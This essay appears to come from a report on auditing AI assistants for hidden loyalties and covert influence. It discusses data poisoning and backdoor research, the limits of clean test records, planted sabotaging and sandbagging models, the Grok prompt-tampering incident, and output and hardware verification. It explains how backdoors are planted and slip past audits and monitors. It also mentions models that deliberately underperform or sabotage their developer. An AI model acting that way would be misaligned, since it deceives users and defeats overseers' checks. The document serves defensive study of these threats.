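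Even a clear preference can have an ambiguous cause. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, while other companies' models recommended it in 15%. This could be a bias towards Anthropic's business, or a side effect of training a model to know that it is called Claude. Google's models, however, recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

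*A research agenda for secret loyalties* says that auditors should check whether an entity has "special action-guiding status" compared with similar entities. To test this, an auditor could suppress the suspected feature and see whether the model's decisions change. But suppressing everything a model represents about Nike, for example, would make it recommend Nike less even if it had no loyalty to the company, because it could no longer recall the shoes. The auditor therefore needs to test decisions where knowledge of the entity makes no difference, such as a choice between two funds with identical figures and different owners. The agenda also warns that a narrow loyalty, in which a trigger leads directly to a fixed response, may leave a fainter trace than a broad one.

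*LoyalLens* (2vane), a small project from a research sprint, is the most direct attempt at such a test. It trained pairs of models on data that was identical except for about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) in the answers, which favoured a fictional principal in one model's data and were neutral in the other's. A probe told the two models apart perfectly, even on prompts that didn't mention the principal, but a probe trained for one principal did not work for another.

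2vane then asked whether the models merely liked the principal or treated its interests as a reason to act. In simplified form, the test fits

y = α + βm,

where y is how strongly the model leans towards the option that favours the principal, and m is how much the principal has at stake. A model that just likes the principal has a high α and leans the same way whatever the stakes. A high β means that the lean grows as the principal has more to gain, which is closer to what people mean by loyalty. The trained models showed liking, not loyalty in this stronger sense, although the probe had separated them from their controls perfectly.

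This is weak evidence about real assistants, because the models had fewer than 2 billion parameters and the probe relied on a control model that differed only in the loyalty. An auditor who had such a control model for a commercial assistant would have the reference version R and could compare the two directly. The distinction between α and β is still useful because it doesn't require a control model. An auditor can raise the stakes for a suspected principal and for several rivals, and check whether only one of the slopes is steep.

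### Records and screening of training data

An auditor can also look for the cause of a loyalty in the training data. *AI Integrity* recommends both filters that detect poisoned content and records of which data the developer used and where it came from. A useful record would list each document's source, who added it, when, and at which stage of training. It would also include a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the document. Forethought, a research organisation, adds in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* that developers should make the records tamper-proof and keep the data so that auditors can search it later. It also suggests treating data created partway through training with extra caution, since an attacker with access to the partly trained model could tailor harmless-looking examples to that model.

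The provenance of training data matters because outsiders can write some of it. In 2025 a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. According to *AI Integrity*, this let users bypass the model's safeguards.

A few hundred training documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a fixed trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents,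 the attack failed. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

For the largest model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, so spot checks are almost useless. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If ordinary documents are about as long, the training set contained roughly 155 million of them, and a random sample of 10,000 would miss all the poisoned ones 98% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, an auditor would need to read about 1.9 million documents. It makes more sense to have a screening model check every document, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, it would raise about 15,500 false alarms alongside at most 250 real ones.

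Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than serving a principal, and Souly and colleagues didn't test how many documents it takes to plant a loyalty. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted survived at the smallest share of poisoned data they tried. But that share was still about 3% of the fine-tuning data, which is why their screening model could find poisoned examples in a small sample.

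A screening model can search training data for open advocacy of a person or company, unusual phrases that repeatedly precede strange text, and many similar documents from one source. An attacker can avoid some of these signs by splitting the poison between early and late training. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* expects each part to look harmless by itself. Shenoy and colleagues tested models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code from fine-tuning examples that were either benign or encrypted. A filter might find nothing wrong with such data, but their add-on reported the learned behavior at least once in 7 of 9 models.

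More generally, screening data by content can miss traits carried by data that looks innocuous. Parikh found an everyday example in three openly documented training pipelines, where the models' brand preferences shifted by 11 to 24 percentage points during the stage that taught them which of two answers is better. A search for brand advice in 260,000 pairs of answers from one pipeline found the favoured brand in only 3 preferred answers and 1 rejected answer. In another pipeline, the preference moved towards brands recommended by the model that had judged the answers. A provenance record should therefore also name the models that wrote or graded the data.

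### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may improve on all these results, but there is a theoretical limit to what inspection can prove. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company hides a backdoor in the model, then sells applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on past applications, but this won't reveal the backdoor.

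Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some such backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Let h be a model from honest training and h′ a backdoored one. For every efficient test T,

|Pr[T flags h′] − Pr[T flags h]| ≤ ε,

where ε is too small to matter in practice. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models will therefore catch only about 5% of backdoored ones, which is no better than flagging models at random. This holds for tests that nobody has invented yet.

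The proof covers only efficient tests, meaning those whose running time stays manageable as the model grows, so a test with unlimited computing power could still succeed. The proof also assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Controlling the data is not enough for the attacker, who must also be able to change the finished model or control the random numbers used in training.

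The result covers any classifier when the auditor can only query the model. For an auditor who can inspect the weights and training data, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two kinds of model, both much simpler than a modern language model. They have therefore shown that no method of inspection can work for all models, but not that a loyalty in a commercial assistant can escape every white-box test.

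Another limit, more important for covert influence, is that an undetectable backdoor has to stay inactive on practically all ordinary inputs, since otherwise an auditor could find it by sampling them. A large enough experiment would therefore expose an assistant that nudged every customer towards one fund. The theorem applies instead to backdoors where the attacker holds a secret key and can insert a specially made phrase into the conversation, for instance through a system prompt or a web page that the assistant reads.

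### What later work adds

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data through its labels (the responses that training attaches to each input) cannot get this kind of protection. Let V be the secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If V reaches the model only through labelled examples, then training has learned V from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If V is too hard for anyone to learn efficiently, the attacker's training can't install it either.

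Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and when it was designed to be unlearnable, both stayed at chance. But the defender in this argument already has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. An auditor who suspects nothing has no such examples, so the result doesn't give that auditor a way to detect a backdoor. It does show that hiding a backdoor cryptographically requires some other route into the model, such as the weights, the random numbers or training inputs designed around the secret.

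A defender might also remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. One of its examples is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Instead of using it to compute x + y directly, you pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. Each of the three additions looks random, so an error planted at x + y no longer matters. The chance that any of the three goes wrong is at most 45%. Because this is below half, repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common answer almost always gives the right sum.

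They proved similar results for models whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. Advice about a pension doesn't follow such a pattern, and nobody has shown how to split a request for it into random questions and reassemble the answer. For language models, the obvious alternative is more training on clean data. This slowly weakened a backdoor in some of Souly and colleagues' experiments, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can survive it. Forethought suggests planting ten known passwords in a model and training them out in the hope that the unknown one disappears too, but whether that works is an open question.

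### Why controlled training still counts as evidence

The theorem rules out any inspection procedure that would pass all honest models and fail all backdoored ones. But it compares two finished models and assumes that the auditor didn't see how the developer made them. An auditor who can check the training has additional evidence. If the declared code, data and random numbers really produced the model and none of them contained a backdoor, the theorem gives no reason to think that the model is backdoored.

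Goldwasser and colleagues propose verified training, in which whoever trains the model proves that they ran the agreed procedure correctly. Their white-box backdoors enter through the random numbers used in training, so the proof must cover those too. The verifier could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn fairly, or several servers could generate them together, provided at least one server is honest. Producing this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, which is a serious obstacle for a large language model.

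Verified training also works best when the customer chooses the procedure and only rents the computers. The developer of an assistant usually chooses both the procedure and the data, so the proof would establish only that the weights came from them, and the auditor would still have to judge whether they were acceptable. The proof would be valid even if the declared data included poisoned documents. Still, the auditor could then search the data and code for a planted loyalty, which the theorem does not make impossible, and combine that search with the behavioural tests.

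Forethought's strongest plan is a less demanding version of this. It combines tamper-proof records of all training data, audits of the finished model, and protection against anyone replacing the model after the audit. Forethought thinks companies will probably have all three by the time a secret loyalty could be catastrophic, but suspects the leading ones now have only the audits.

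## What a clean test record proves

If an auditor runs all of these checks and finds nothing, either the assistant has no hidden behaviour or the audit missed it. Fairly simple mathematics shows how much reassurance the result gives.

### Zero failures in n tests

Suppose an assistant misbehaves in a fraction p of its conversations. One random conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent ones are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees n clean conversations can rule out any p that would have made this result very unlikely. With the usual cut-off of 5%, the highest rate still allowed solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

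p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies this bound to an imaginary assistant that has 100 million conversations a day.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate still allowed | Failures a day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.5 million |
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
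| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the assistant may never misbehave. But 3,000 clean tests can't distinguish an assistant that never misbehaves from one that misbehaves 100,000 times a day.

The tests also have to be independent. Lamerton and Roger's 30 answers per questioning method came from ten prompts. If the behaviour depends mostly on the prompt, this is closer to ten tests than 30. Ten clean tests are consistent with a rate as high as 26%, compared with 9.5% for 30.

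The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the model that marks the transcripts misses half the failures, the bound doubles to about 6/n. The bound doesn't apply to an assistant that slants every answer very slightly. Detecting that slant calls for the equivalence tests on people described earlier.

### The bound covers only the conversations sampled

Suppose a loyalty's activation condition occurs in one conversation in a million, and the behaviour then appears 70% of the time, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's models. The chance that 3,000 random tests reveal it even once is

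1 − (1 − 0.7/1,000,000)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2%.

The bound is still correct here, since the true rate of 0.7 in a million is far below 0.1%. But at 100 million conversations a day, the assistant would serve its principal 70 times a day, and those may be the only conversations the principal cares about. A tester would need about 4.3 million random conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

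An auditor who knew the activation condition could write conversations that meet it. Five such conversations would have a 99.8% chance of revealing the behaviour, as long as the model didn't recognise them as tests. Choosing the right conversations can therefore matter far more than running many.

A record of 3,000 clean conversations about pensions in English is no evidence of how the assistant discusses elections in Hindi. A certifier who wanted to promise a rate of covert influence below 0.1% in each of 1,000 kinds of conversation would need about 3 million tests, or about 3,000 for each kind.

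### How much a clean audit should change your mind

The 95% in the bound is not the probability that the assistant is safe. To calculate that probability, an auditor needs a starting estimate, q, of the probability that the assistant has a hidden behaviour, and the audit's sensitivity, s.

Imagine 1,000 assistants, of which 50 have a hidden behaviour, so q is 5%. Suppose the audit never raises a false alarm. If s is 10%, it catches 5 of the 50, and 995 assistants pass. Of those, 45 still have a hidden behaviour, which is 4.5%. In general, the probability left after a clean audit is

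q(1 − s)/(1 − qs).

The top of the fraction is the share of assistants that have a hidden behaviour and still pass, and the bottom is the share of all assistants that pass. If s is 90%, a clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 5% to about 0.5%. Equivalently, a clean audit multiplies the odds of a hidden behaviour by 1 − s, whatever they were before.

The 3,000 random conversations above have a sensitivity of 0.2% for that particular loyalty. Someone who thought it 5% likely that the assistant had the loyalty should think it 4.99% likely after a clean result.

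False alarms make little difference to a clean result. If the audit with 90% sensitivity also wrongly flags 10% of assistants with no hidden behaviour, the probability that an assistant that passes has a hidden behaviour rises only from 0.52% to 0.58%. False alarms matter much more when the audit flags an assistant. Of the 1,000 assistants, it would flag 45 with a hidden behaviour and 95 without one.

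Nobody has good data on q, so an auditor should publish s and let readers supply their own estimate of q. At the moment, q may matter more than the test results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2026 that the main reason it is acceptable to release models like Anthropic's Mythos is that they seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the first place, not that developers had assessed their alignment. It expects audits to matter more in future, since models may become more capable, more misaligned and better at evading detection. Covert influence is a less extreme risk than catastrophe, but probably a more likely one, because many companies have a commercial motive for it.

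### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

To estimate s, someone has to mix model organisms with unaltered models and give them all to auditors without saying which are which. The share of model organisms that the auditors catch is an estimate of s, and the share of unaltered models that they wrongly flag is an estimate of the false alarm rate. Auditing the real assistant can't reveal s, because nobody knows whether it covertly influences its users.

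If the auditors find all k planted cases, the zero-failure bound applies to their misses, so their sensitivity s is at least 0.05^(1/k) with 95% confidence. Finding all of 59 planted cases supports a sensitivity of at least 95%. If they miss one, they need 93 planted cases in total to support the same claim.

Published trials have been much smaller. In *Auditing games for sandbagging*, Jordan and Joseph describe a game with five models. Some were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and the others were benign decoys. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access wasn't enough to identify the sandbagging models.

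*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. A human working with an automated agent flagged all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and neither of the two benign ones. In an earlier trial, reported in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The table shows the lowest sensitivity that each result supports with 95% confidence. It also shows the probability that a model has the behaviour that the audit looks for after a clean audit with that sensitivity, if the probability beforehand was 5%.

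| Trial | Planted cases found | Lowest sensitivity supported | Probability left, from 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's audit before release | 3 of 3 | 37% | 3.2% |
| Anthropic's automated agent | 7 of 10 | 39% | 3.1% |
| An imaginary larger trial | 59 of 59 | 95% | 0.3% |

Treutlein and colleagues conclude that their audit would detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. Catching three saboteurs out of three isn't enough to establish this, since an auditor who misses half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. Presumably they were also confident because the sabotage was so blatant.

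The 59 cases also have to be really different from one another. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, so an auditor who is good at spotting flattery gets credit for it four times. Sheshadri and colleagues also used 12 of the models to develop their tools. That is sensible when comparing tools, but a trial of sensitivity should use only models the auditors have never worked with.

### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

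The weakest step in the argument is assuming that a test detects real secret loyalties as well as it detects planted ones. Nobody has a collection of real ones to check this against, so a test that detects 95% of planted loyalties could detect a much smaller share of real ones.

Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, for example, whereas someone planting a real loyalty would probably try hard to conceal it. AuditBench suggests how much such training choices matter. Its groups of models differed only in how the researchers had trained them, yet its investigator's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. If these rates were sensitivities, a clean audit would lower a 5% suspicion to 2.5% for a model from the easiest group and to 3.9% for one from the hardest.

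A team that had to produce 59 altered models on a budget might also be tempted to plant mostly simple backdoors, because these can take far less training data. Lamerton and Roger trained one for comparison, in which a fixed phrase made the model declare its love for the politician. It worked every time after about 900 training examples, while the loyalty needed about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%.

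The trial instead underestimates s if auditors miss a planted behaviour only because the model doesn't show it reliably, as may have happened with Lamerton and Roger's models.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests a cautious way to handle doubtful assumptions like this one, which is to estimate the probability that the assumption holds and suppose that the system fails whenever it doesn't. If half of real hidden behaviours resemble the planted ones, and an audit finds 95% of that half and none of the rest, its real sensitivity is 47.5%. A clean result then lowers a 5% suspicion to 2.7%, rather than to the 0.3% it would reach if all real hidden behaviours resembled the planted ones. Planting another hundred cases of the same kind would hardly change these figures.

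Making the cases realistic and varied would help more. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which training methods best reproduce the difficulty of auditing future models. A certifier could also give the planting team the access and budget of a plausible attacker, and have the team alter copies of the assistant up for certification.

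### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Some newer methods estimate rates far below 3/n by concentrating on the conversations or answers most likely to go wrong. A model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of them got at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times.

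To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, drew k answers from this altered version, and corrected for the change:

rate ≈ (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/P′(xᵢ).

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P(xᵢ) and P′(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the real model and the altered model give that answer. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the real one gets a weight of 1/1,000. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy, which is closer to covert influence than harmful requests are.

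Each estimate applies to only one prompt, though, and small changes of wording can change the rate greatly. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but an innocent rewording raised it to 19%.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate the frequency of rare behaviour without altering the model. They start many answers at once, pause at intervals, drop some of the unpromising ones and copy those that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the estimate is right on average. They tested this on a small story-writing model with a prompt that led to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. One of the better versions gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000, but single runs had a standard deviation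 of 2.00, and about 3% of runs gave an estimate of zero. It was as efficient as ordinary sampling with about twice as many samples, a fairly modest gain.

An estimate of zero is dangerous because it looks like a clean result. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests on Llama, an older method returned zero in all five runs, although the true rate, estimated from 10,000 ordinary samples, was about 0.25%.

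*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied which prompts trigger a rare output, using tiny models and probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Methods that search through possible prompts often found no trigger and so estimated the probability as zero. A method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activity avoided this but tended to overestimate. Which method scored best depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. A certifier should probably prefer the method that overestimates, because investigating a false alarm is less harmful than putting a bad assistant into use.

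In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how the highest probability of an unwanted behaviour from any one prompt rises as the number of prompts grows. They estimated this probability, p, for each test prompt and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds tends to rise in a straight line with log n, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger n.

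When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, their forecasts for the single worst prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and always to prompts from the same source as the test prompts.

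These methods suit behaviours that vary by degree, such as flattery, where the worst prompts in a small test resemble the even worse ones in a larger set. A planted loyalty may instead appear only when a prompt meets a specific condition. If none of the 900 prompts meets it, the ten highest scores give no information about what happens when one does. Importance sampling has a similar problem, because the auditor has to know which behaviour to make more common. Both methods would improve a certificate's claims about sycophancy, but I expect neither to find a well-hidden loyalty.

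### Why aircraft software has the same problem

Engineers who certify safety-critical software have faced these limits for decades. In 1993, the usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In a paper that year, Littlewood and Strigini asked how much testing would show that a program meets such a target.

Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and the tester starts with no idea what it is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program runs for another t hours without one is

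t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run without failure for some length of time has an even chance of failing within the same length of time again. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. Showing that it has an even chance of lasting a billion hours would therefore take a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, an assistant that has passed 3,000 test conversations has an even chance of failing in the next 3,000. At 100 million conversations a day, it would have those 3,000 conversations in under three seconds.

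A tester who starts out confident in the software needs to test it less, but that confidence has to come from something other than the tests. A development method's good track record provides surprisingly little. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and the tester had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 91% after nine good products.

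Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, because the most frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a tester needs new evidence that the repaired program is reliable. Likewise, a developer who retrains an assistant after a failed test can't simply add the new clean results to the old ones.

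Safety engineers therefore use other evidence as well. They keep designs simple and change trusted ones in small steps. They prove mathematically that a design has certain properties, although the proof relies on a description of the system and its surroundings that may be wrong. They sometimes have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that comparing them can reveal mistakes. This has limited benefit because the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two audit teams may likewise miss the same well-hidden loyalties, in which case the second clean audit adds little evidence.

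Most of this doesn't apply well to language models. A model with billions of weights isn't simple, retraining may not be a small change, and nobody can define "does not covertly influence users" precisely enough to prove it.

The most useful approach is probably to design the system so that less depends on the assistant. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for British nuclear power stations didn't let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. A bank could similarly let a short program rank its funds by a published rule and use the assistant only to explain the ranking. Or it could add an independent check on each recommendation. If the target is one biased recommendation in a million, and the check reliably catches 99% of them, the assistant itself can make up to one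 in 10,000. Showing that takes about 30,000 clean tests instead of 3 million. But the 99% figure also needs evidence, and a check that runs on the same model might have the same bias.

About 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought their argument still held. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, so it mattered more whether the test set-up and the marking could be trusted. They added that the limit on what anyone can certify depends on the system and the evidence available, and that they had not set a fixed number. When the evidence falls short of the requirement, they would rather people openly accept a higher risk, or not use the system, than claim more than the evidence supports.

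## Keeping the certificate true after release

All the evidence so far concerns the system the auditor tested. Within weeks, people may be using a different system with the same name, because the model is only one part of the product and the other parts can change too.

### What can change under the same name

The developer can replace the weights, fine-tune them, or serve a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. The operator can rewrite the system prompt in seconds. Memory, which stores facts about a user between conversations, makes the assistant a little different for each person. New tools let it do things the auditor never saw, such as placing orders. If it searches the web, it reads pages that didn't exist during the audit. A company can add an advertising layer, a separate program that works sponsored products into the answers. Many people in the hidden-advertising experiment didn't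 recognise this kind of content as advertising.

A change to the system prompt caused one of the best-known failures. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone altered the instructions of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X so that it would give a specific response on a political topic, according to the xAI statement in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics. Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the subject, SpaceDaily reported. xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompts (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

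xAI blamed only the prompt, so an audit of the weights would presumably have given the same result that morning as the day before. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, change its review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, and The Decoder (2025) notes that it has since posted the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In July xAI had to remove another directive after Grok produced more toxic content, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes. Publishing prompts is useful, but a file on GitHub doesn't prove that the running bot uses that file. Users also caught the May change quickly because the answers were so absurd. A prompt that made Grok slightly kinder to one political party might have lasted for months.

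Outsiders can change what an assistant says without changing any of its components. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that ranked himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries were repeating it as fact, he told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A Business Insider reporter then tried to displace him with her own article, but failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because other pages were repeating his claim by then, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

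The trick works best on questions that few other pages answer, so hot dogs were an easy case. But Germain also found companies using it to promote medical products and retirement accounts, and BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes consultants who sell it as "generative engine optimization". It also cites a study by the marketing firm Ahrefs in which ChatGPT drew on blogs and online lists for about 67% of its recommendations. Google told the BBC that its AI summaries were 99% free of spam.

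In these cases the hidden interest belongs to whoever wrote the page. The assistant's maker may know nothing about it, but the user still gets a company's advertisement in the assistant's voice. A certifier can't approve the web in advance but can test how the assistant handles it. The certifier could give the assistant saved search results in which a company ranks itself first, replace the company's name with another, and count how often the recommendation changes to match and how often the answer mentions who wrote the ranking. The certificate would then cover how the assistant treats sources, even if their content later changes.

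### Comparing outputs

Someone who relies on a certificate also needs to know that the certified model is the one answering. The easiest check is to compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) collects completions from both and measures whether they differ more between the two sources than within each. The test needs only text, but *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider replaced a small model with a compressed version of itself, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. Different serving software could also make the same model look like two different ones.

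A newer test allows for such innocent differences. The company TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, assumes that the auditor has the weights of the claimed model and can calculate how surprising that model would find each answer. For an answer of L tokens, the score is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), summed over t = 1, …, L.

Here sₜ is the surprise of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), and Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's predictions at that point. Answers that really come from the model should score around zero. The auditor adjusts the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, until the scores centre on zero. This corrects for differences that affect every answer. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with what honest providers' settings would produce.

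With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time across 26 services. When a provider secretly sent 10% of requests to another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. In one setting, though, the test never detected a provider sending 10% of requests to an older release of the same model, even with 400 requests.

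Most leading assistants have secret weights, so an outsider can't calculate these scores for them. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares answers with a stored fingerprint of the claimed model's earlier answers. With 250 requests, the method clearly separated honest service from complete substitution for all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including pairs of Claude models. An auditor could record such a fingerprint on the day of certification and compare new answers with it every week.

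Both tests are designed to catch providers who save money by substituting a cheaper model. A provider with a political aim could substitute a disloyal model in one conversation in a thousand, and an auditor sending 200 requests would then have only an 18% chance of reaching it. *API-TAIL* also counts an ordinary default system prompt as an honest difference. This makes sense for checking that customers get the model they paid for, but the test could miss a change like the one to Grok's prompt, particularly if none of the auditor's questions touched on the affected topic.

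### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation lets a verifier check what software and weights a chip has loaded. A protected area of the processor, often called a secure enclave, computes a short digital fingerprint of the software and weights as they load. It signs the fingerprint, together with a random number from the verifier, using a key that the manufacturer built in. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old signed statement. The verifier then checks whether the fingerprint matches that of the audited version. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) includes secure enclaves among the safeguards that could let outsiders examine a model without exposing the developer's secrets.

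Attestation has no statistical error rate, since the fingerprint either matches or doesn't. It should also require far less computing than a mathematical proof of the whole computation, because the chip runs the model once and signs a statement. But the verifier has to trust the manufacturer, the chip's design and whoever has physical access to the chip. Anyone who extracts the signing key can sign such a statement for any model.

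The attestation covers only what the chip fingerprinted. An attestation of Grok's weights alone would have stayed valid throughout the incident in May, while one that included the system prompt would have failed at the first check after 3:15 a.m. A useful attestation would therefore cover the prompt, the list of tools and the program that assembles the final answer. An advertising layer on another server could still alter answers, unless the user's app accepted only those signed inside the enclave. Web pages and memories change too often to fingerprint in advance, so the attestation can cover only the code that fetches them.

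Attestation also depends on digital signatures being impossible to forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, said there was no immediate threat to the public, and said the newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Both companies plan to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. The public can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect any signatures used for attestation, so a certificate that relies on attestation should name its signature scheme and lapse if that scheme fails. New certificates should use the post-quantum standards from the start.

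### Proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the developer to one set of weights without listing them. The server then sends each answer with a proof that the committed model produced exactly that text from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and faking one is practically impossible. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance that a false proof passes at about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

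Until recently such proofs were far too slow for models of a useful size. Sable proves a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents. The proof is about 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for the published systems it compares. Where developers reported slowdowns, they ranged from 10 to 1,000 times.

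*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that checks only part of the computation. The server commits to all the internal values of a run, then reveals a few of them on request. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof using an older system. The guarantee is weaker because it assumes a different model would produce noticeably different internal values.

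Sable has two drawbacks for a certifier. Its proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary between machines. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions, so the auditor must test the whole-number version. The proofs also leak information, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal secret weights. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the weights and has proved answers from a model with 400 billion parameters. But by default each proof checks only one token, and it doesn't check the random choices a model makes when picking words.

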